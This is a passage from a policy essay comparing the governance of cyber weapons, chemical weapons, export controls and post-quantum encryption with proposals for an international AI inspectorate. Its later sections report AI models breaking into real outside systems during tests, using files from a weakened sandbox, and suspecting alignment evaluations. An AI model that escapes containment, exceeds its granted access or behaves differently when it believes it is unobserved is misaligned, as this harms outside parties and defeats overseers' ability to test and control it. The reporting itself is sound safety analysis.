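The UN cybercrime convention isn't in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that it has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, and that the United States hasn't signed. Governments are already discussing additions. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI, while Russia's longer list of proposed offences includes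 some involving "historical content". The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before they accept any new offence. In January 2026, members also failed to agree on rules of procedure, mainly because they disagreed about how much outside groups could participate.

Neither treaty restricts what governments do to each other. A country could join both, prosecute its criminals and still run an operation like NotPetya.

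### Voluntary norms

A series of UN expert groups has dealt with governments' own conduct in cyberspace. One agreed in 2013 that international law applies there, and another recommended 11 voluntary norms in 2015. Under these norms, governments should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. They should also encourage people to report software flaws.

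On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The six Russian officers were later charged over both this attack and NotPetya.

Stuxnet came before the norms, but it exposes a weakness in them. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by lawyers of how international law applies to cyber war, classes Stuxnet as a use of force. A government could still argue that such an attack was self-defence against a nuclear weapons programme, and if that argument held, the norm on critical infrastructure wouldn't forbid the attack. NotPetya is a clearer case, because it disrupted hospitals, banks and transport in a country that had not attacked Russia. Several governments condemned it and the European Union later imposed sanctions, but no international body had the job of deciding whether Russia had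 broken the norms. The norms gave critics a standard to cite, but there is little sign that they changed what Russia did.

#### The permanent mechanism

A working group open to all UN members took over from the expert groups and finished in July 2025. Its final report repeats that the 11 norms are "voluntary" and "non-binding". The group's clearest practical result was a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident. Over 115 countries had joined the directory by the group's last session, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*. The directory resembles the nuclear hotline, but a list of offices is harder to use than a line between two leaders, and it still depends on officials answering truthfully.

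The group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. It held its first full meeting in July 2026 and is setting up two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect themselves. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes disputes over who should choose the groups' leaders and which outside organizations may attend. A deeper disagreement dates from the earlier talks, when France, the United States and others wanted to focus on carrying out the 11 norms, as Digital Watch reports, while other countries wanted to write new ones.

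With a permanent body, diplomats don't have to renegotiate a mandate every few years. But the body has no inspectors, and Global Partners Digital's *Consensus at what cost?* (2025) warns that the concessions made to reach agreement on it raise serious concerns for cyber governance.

### Export controls

In 2013, governments also tried export controls, which had worked better for physical goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 exporting countries that grew out of Cold War trade controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its list of goods that need an export licence. Britain and France wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that would use it against dissidents.

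The wording also restricted people who defend computers. Researchers often have to send details of a flaw to a foreign colleague or manufacturer before anyone can fix it, and the tools they use to test defences can resemble those used to attack. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, hundreds of companies and researchers objected. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a contest in Tokyo that paid people to find and report flaws. The Commerce Department dropped the draft, and in 2017 members exempted the reporting of flaws and the response to attacks. The American rule took effect only in 2022.

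The benefits of these export controls are harder to find. Israel isn't a member but follows the same list, and its government licensed the sale of Pegasus, a spyware program that researchers later found on the phones of journalists and activists. Licensing can restrain a company only if the government wants to restrain it. Software is also harder to stop at the border than equipment such as centrifuges, because a seller can email it without going through customs.

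### Whether cyber attack can be a global catastrophe

Nye wrote that cyber attack "does not pose an existential threat". He cited the RAND analyst Martin Libicki, who reasoned that losing computer networks could return people to the economy of the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return them to the Stone Age.

The damage so far supports this view. NotPetya's $10 billion was about 0.01% of world output in 2017, far below Bostrom's threshold of more than half. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a major attack on a payment system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, or $16 trillion in its most severe scenario. Even the higher figure is about 3% of world output over those five years. People can also repair computers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million machines, and most organizations recovered within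 days.

But a modern society might not be able to fall back on the economy of the 1990s, because it no longer has the paper records, spare equipment or trained staff. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours in 2015 partly because they could still operate the switches by hand. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but it needed a surviving copy of some essential data, which it had only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana. If an attack disabled the electricity, communications and water of several large countries for months, many people could die, and repair crews would need the same services to do their work. Past attackers may also have wanted to do much less harm than they could have.

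On present evidence, a cyber attack seems unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by itself. The greater concern is that it could contribute to one by corrupting nuclear warning systems or disrupting a pandemic response. That would make cyber attacks mainly a risk factor in Ord's sense, and one that AI is increasing.

### Encryption before quantum computers

Cyber security also offers one of the best examples of people building protection before a danger arrives. Much of internet encryption relies on problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve, such as factoring large numbers. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody is known to have built one large enough.

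The American standards agency NIST began a public competition for replacements in 2016, and researchers from many countries tried to break the candidates. In 2022, two researchers broke one in about an hour on an ordinary computer, while NIST was still considering it. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

The standard came thirty years after the warning, which may still be too late for some secrets, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. An organization that needs six years to replace its encryption, and whose messages must stay secret for ten, is already late if a suitable quantum computer will exist within 16 years. CyberScoop reports that American agencies face a deadline of 2030, when older methods such as RSA are due for formal deprecation, and that NIST has lost staff it needs for the transition.

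#### The lattice findings

Two of the three standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems. Its unreleased Claude models found the algorithm, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

The algorithm doesn't break the standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers concluded that it would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

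The discovery matters because the work grows more slowly than exponentially as the lattices get larger. The algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which for the simplest lattices means a number of steps like n^(c · log n), where n measures the size of each component and c is a constant. With base-2 logarithms and a c of 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2^64 to 2^81, while exponential growth of 2^n would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. Such an algorithm can still be useless in practice if c is large, since a c of 16 would raise the work at n = 256 from 2^64 to 2^1024. The standards also keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so the improved growth rate doesn't apply to them directly.

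CIRG expects the attack to improve, and says the key question is whether improvements will let attackers break the standards with fewer resources. It recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break today's older encryption with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to speed up the transition. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in giving similar advice.

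CIRG also encourages organizations to combine methods based on different mathematics, since these are less likely to fail together. It recommends designing systems so that people can quickly replace any method that fails. NIST calls this "crypto agility", and it protects against future discoveries.

This danger was easier to prepare for than most. People knew from Shor's proof what to guard against, and researchers could test the defences in public. The transition also needed no treaty or inspection, because an organization that changes its encryption protects its own secrets even if its rivals do nothing.

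### Four facts for comparison

Nobody has a good measure of the danger from cyber attacks. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but these were mostly from fraud, and many victims never report. The Record quotes an estimate of $10.5 trillion a year for the whole world, but that would be nearly a tenth of world output, which is hard to believe. Neither figure is much help in estimating the chance of a globally catastrophic attack.

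| Question | Cyber weapons |
|---|---|
| How long from the first demonstration to the first binding global treaty? | No global treaty is in force 38 years after the Morris worm, a program that disrupted the early internet in 1988. The Budapest Convention on crime came after 13 years, but Russia and China never joined. |
| Is there verification? | None for cyber arsenals. Investigators can often identify an attacker, but it may take months. |
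| What came from earlier regimes? | Nuclear risk centres, the idea of a hotline, and export controls. Nuclear accounting did not transfer, because people can copy cyber weapons. |
| Did measured danger fall and stay down? | No. Patches close particular flaws, but reported losses have risen and programmers keep introducing new flaws. The chance of a catastrophic attack is unknown. |

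## What has carried over, up to artificial intelligence

Governments have sometimes deliberately copied a nuclear institution, or extended one institution to cover several technologies. These cases are the best places to look for carry-over, because documents record the link and some of the institutions have been running for decades.

Counting such measures isn't enough. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, compares the controls on nuclear, biological and information technology in a table of 27 kinds of measure, from treaties to codes of ethics. Governments, companies or scientific bodies had adopted 25 of them for biology, 22 for nuclear technology (one only in part) and 5 for information technology. Biology has the highest count even though it lacked international oversight. Each case therefore needs evidence of both a traceable link and a reason to think the danger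 fell.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

When diplomats negotiated a ban on chemical weapons in the 1980s and early 1990s, the IAEA ran the only international inspection system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, closely resembles the IAEA. Both have an assembly of all members, a smaller council that favours countries with large industries, and a secretariat with inspectors. Dorn and Rolya, in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the IAEA*, found that the OPCW's rules on inspectors' access and appointment drew on lessons from nuclear safeguards, and UNIDIR's *On-Site Inspections* (2023) traces the OPCW's verification system partly to the IAEA.

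The borrowers knew that they couldn't copy everything. The US Department of Energy had asked three national laboratories which nuclear methods would work for chemicals. Mullen, in *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarized their findings and concluded that IAEA safeguards were not a direct model, for several reasons:

- Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that instruments can detect without opening a container. Inspectors had no comparable tool for most chemicals.
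- Nuclear fuel stays available for checking for years. A chemical may exist only briefly before the factory turns it into something else.
- Most nuclear sites hold items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies. Most chemical plants process materials in bulk, and many can switch from one product to another.

Accounting for every kilogram would have been very expensive and often impossible. But Mullen thought inspectors could adapt seals, cameras, random sampling and short-notice visits, along with a central laboratory that national laboratories support. The OPCW now relies on a network of such laboratories.

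Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also tried to improve on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The convention requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons, whereas the earlier treaty lets five countries keep nuclear ones. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at 12 hours' notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop it. However, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

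By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, all that the convention's members had declared (OPCW, 2023). More than nine tenths had belonged to Russia and the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to begin destroying their stocks, so much of this destruction might have happened without the convention. But the inspectors gave each side evidence that the other was keeping its word, and they gave smaller owners such as Albania and India a procedure to follow. This is the strongest case of carry-over, because the link is documented and the weapons have been destroyed. It is less informative about global catastrophe, because chemical weapons were never likely to cause one.

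The inspectorate also inherited a weakness seen in Iraq before 1991, which is that inspectors who mostly check declarations can miss what a government leaves out. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed about 1,400 people, and declared weapons at 26 locations. Inspectors appeared to have overseen the end of its programme by 2016, as SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, recounts, but the government attacked civilians with sarin again in 2017. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that they had previously missed, the Associated Press (2026) reported. They could look for them only because rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

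### Export controls after the Cold War

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom kept separate lists for arms, industrial equipment and atomic technology. Selling a listed item to the bloc required the consent of every member, which in effect gave the United States a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*.

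CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, but much of its work continued. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how the Nuclear Suppliers Group took over the atomic list, while Wassenaar replaced the industrial list with a narrower one. The governments that had run CoCom also helped to found Wassenaar.

CoCom's veto did not carry over to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Each government decides for itself what to sell, under a rule of "national discretion" that the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* dates to January 1994. CoCom's members had agreed on which countries to keep technology from, but Wassenaar's members include Russia, which can block new entries to the control lists because changes require consensus. In September 2024, the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment that it had worked out with like-minded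 governments outside the arrangement.

It is hard to show that Wassenaar has reduced any danger. Even CoCom, with its veto, had serious leaks. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviet Union machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. There is a stronger case that the nuclear list helped, because enrichment equipment is specialized and, by Harris's count, fewer than ten countries supplied it or related technology.

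### Money for dismantling weapons

In 1991 the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads over the next two decades. American officials also used its budget, contractors and agreements with host governments to work on chemical and biological sites. At one of these sites, in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, crews used American money to dismantle a factory that Biopreparat had designed to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilization.

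Here a budget and an organization moved from one technology to another, and the danger plausibly fell, since a factory that could make anthrax no longer exists. But the method was less complete for germs than for bombs. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, which couldn't easily have replaced it. Pathogens are much easier to replace, so much of the biological work went into safer laboratories, disease surveillance and civilian jobs for former weapons scientists.

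The programme also depended on the host country's consent. Russia accepted help with its missiles but kept its military biological laboratories closed, and in 2013 it let the main agreement lapse. In 2022 it accused the United States of using the programme to develop biological weapons in Ukraine. The UN Security Council declined to open the investigation that Russia requested. There are no international inspectors for biological weapons, so the United States had no clean inspection report to cite against the accusation.

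### One rule for three kinds of weapon

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their ingredients from terrorists and other groups outside government. The Council acted soon after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A nuclear scandal thus led to a new legal duty on biological weapons. The duty mattered more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones because a separate treaty already covered the protection of nuclear material.

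Nearly every country has sent the Council at least one report on its laws. But the resolution asks for "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and it has no inspectors. Controls that rely on measuring how much material is held work for plutonium but not for germs. A country can also pass a law and never enforce it. Nobody has compared attempted thefts before and after 2004 in a way that would isolate the resolution's effect, so whether it has reduced the danger is unknown.

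### When borrowing works

Harris places nuclear, biological and information technology on a line from easiest to hardest to govern. In 2016, fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, governments controlled exports of more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and about 15 billion devices were connected to the internet. The cases suggest five conditions that help a safeguard work in a new setting.

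| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce material or other bottleneck | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Some key ingredients | Made-to-order DNA, in part | None | Advanced chips |
| Activity that outsiders can observe | Much of it | Stockpiles more than production | Very little | Very little | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
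| Few actors | Yes | Few stockpiles, many factories | No | No | Few at the frontier, many behind it |
| State control | Mostly | Of weapons, not of industry | No | No | No |
| Agreement on what to forbid | Partial | Yes | Yes | Only for some crimes | No |

The chemical case shows that a safeguard can succeed without all five. Thousands of private plants handle relevant chemicals, hardly any of which are scarce. But governments agreed on a complete ban, and most of the weapons were in stockpiles, so inspectors could watch workers destroy them. The biological convention had a similar ban but no inspectors or stockpiles to count. This suggests that a safeguard needs at least agreement and something to count, though there are too few cases to prove it.

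International agreements to limit a technology are hard to reach. Harris argues that governments rarely limit their own use of a technology unless many lives are at stake, and that countries without the technology expect a reward for giving up its military use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered those countries help with civilian nuclear power. Cyber attacks have caused few known deaths, and access to computers can't serve as a reward because every country already has them.

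Engineering can also change what outsiders can observe. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. They could tell the two apart by satellite, and in 1972 they agreed on limits.

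### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three leaders of the AI company OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of the idea the next month. The more detailed proposals treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could check whether developers were keeping to a limit on training:

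1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can gather a large number in secret.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is helping to train.
3. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the record.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run and still held the evidence, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But inspectors can only sample the chips they know about, which is the weakness Iraq and Syria exploited.

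Chips are a bottleneck for AI because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide.

#### How many chips are too many

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

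European Union law presumes that a model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A leading chip of 2023 could do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^25 would need about 3,200 such chips for three months, and a run a hundred times as large would need 320,000. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, matching the larger run's performance would take 40,000 chips after two years and 5,000 after four.

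Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An inspectorate that could detect a hidden training run using 320,000 chips might therefore miss one that reached the same capability two years later with fewer chips. The inspectorate would still be useful if the greatest danger always came from the newest and largest models, which still need enormous numbers of chips.

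Chip counting also does little about copying. A finished model is a file, so a thief can copy it without anything going missing, as with a virus or a cyber weapon. Running millions of copies would still take many chips, so inspectors might limit how widely a stolen model did harm, but they couldn't recover it.

#### What inspectors would see

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed in large part because mutual inspection exposes secrets. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. The order of the steps made this worse, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress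 and its uranium supplies, both unknown to the Americans, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

A survey of data centres would raise the same problem. It would show a rival how much computing power a country had and which sites to attack in a war. In the 1960s West Germany worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they could learn little from its reactors about the rest of its economy or its army. Inspectors could learn much more from an AI data centre, because the same building may also be used for military planning, banking and drug research.

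Mullen found that early estimates of the cost and intrusiveness of nuclear inspections were far too high. Cameras and automatic instruments later reduced both, and the IAEA learned to protect confidential information reasonably well. This offers some encouragement for AI, where engineers might design chips that let inspectors verify how owners used them without seeing the data. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a government determined to cheat.

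Time is another constraint. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause in which the United States and China would send inspectors to count each other's chips. In Gan's model of such an agreement, halving the resources needed for monitoring makes a pause worth keeping for about 32 months instead of 19, still well short of five years. The model leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes, so a real agreement might be harder to sustain.

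#### A narrower inspectorate

AI is better placed than cyber weapons on the five conditions, but worse placed than nuclear material. The most important missing condition is agreement on what to forbid. The IAEA looks for material that could go into bombs, and nobody disputes what a bomb is. With AI, a company can use the same training methods for a model that designs medicines and one that designs pathogens. A treaty would therefore have to limit the size of training runs or require safety tests, and governments haven't agreed on either.

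Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology already has great economic value in most countries. When governments discussed control of atomic energy in the 1940s, they owned nearly all of the technology and nobody was yet making money from it. An AI agency would need to offer countries something in return for inspections, as the IAEA did. It could most obviously offer access to chips or to the strongest models, though that would also spread the technology.

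*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) argues from the failure of the Baruch Plan that limited, targeted enforcement may be more practical than a single authority that owns a dangerous technology. The history of the IAEA fits this view, since governments founded it 11 years after Baruch's proposal and gave it a much smaller job. A reasonable counterpart for AI would be an inspectorate that checked only the largest training runs, though it couldn't offer the lasting assurance that people may expect from an inspectorate.

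### What AI developers have borrowed so far

While governments have discussed treaties, AI companies have adopted methods from biology, nuclear engineering and banking. Some of these methods faced their first hard test in 2026.

#### Safety levels and containment

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", which it said it had loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels. A model with more dangerous abilities needs stronger protection before the company may use or sell it. The original rules dealt mainly with theft of models and misuse by customers.

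Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that year in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened, but it judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

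Meta and Google had similar failures. Both confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Biologists would recognize part of the problem. A high-containment laboratory has several barriers, and staff check the air pressure and seals because they assume equipment will sometimes fail. The AI testers had borrowed the idea of matching precautions to danger, but one configuration mistake defeated their containment. A model trained to find weaknesses in computer systems may also find one in its own container, whereas a pathogen doesn't look for a way out.

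OpenAI's response was closer to laboratory practice. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Software can send thousands of messages in that time.

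Anthropic's newer model shows some sign of improvement. The company's testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, the closed environment in which they run a model, to see whether the model would use files or passwords from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). At 3.1%, a model given 20 such opportunities would still have a 47% chance of taking at least one, if each were independent.

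#### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

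A British regulator can reject a safety case and stop the work, whereas OpenAI adopted the practice voluntarily. Oil engineers also know a good deal about how pipes and valves fail. AI developers have much less experience of how a new model might fail, so they have to base more of the safety case on tests.

Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's safety cases are too new to have a track record.

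#### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access much like its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations.

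METR has already publicly criticized Anthropic as a result of its work there. In November, after seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers outside the company therefore have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

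Bank examiners have the legal power to demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR has neither power, so it could find a danger and have no way to make a company act. Even legal powers haven't always been enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own staff had not acted forcefully enough.

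Evaluators also depend on staff willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Either way, the dispute could make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

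#### A channel between governments

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the nuclear hotline but has not yet been shown to descend from it. Nobody has published evidence that it uses the same equipment, staff or procedures, as the American and Russian channel for cyber warnings did.

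There is no public record of either government using the channel in an emergency. It may also be harder to use well than the hotline. A government knows when it has launched a missile, but a company may be the first to learn that its model has broken into a foreign network, and it may not learn quickly. The channel will help only if companies tell their governments promptly and the other government believes the intrusion was accidental, when it could reasonably suspect espionage.

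### Whether the old analogies mislead

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the Baruch Plan as a source of lessons for AI but list many reasons to be cautious about applying them. People could see what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas some of the worst dangers from AI are still theoretical. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to an army. They also stress that the Baruch Plan is a single case and failed for so many reasons that removing one would probably not have saved it.

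People can also pick the analogy that suits them. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and from the missile limits of the 1970s that bitter rivals can still cooperate. Both lessons are fair, but they support different conclusions, and neither shows which case AI resembles. Someone who compares AI to electricity will worry about how society adapts, while someone who compares it to nuclear weapons will want inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask which historical comparisons a proposal relies on and what evidence would challenge it.

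The best reply comes from the chemical weapons inspectorate. Mullen accepted nearly every objection to treating chemicals like plutonium, then worked out which nuclear methods would still work for chemicals. The objections are therefore strong against copying a whole institution, but much weaker against borrowing one part at a time and testing each in its new setting.

AI offers unusual opportunities for such tests. A developer can put a model through thousands of simulated escapes, change one safeguard and try again, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis. But models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave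 differently when it doesn't, so good results could overstate how well the borrowed safeguards work.
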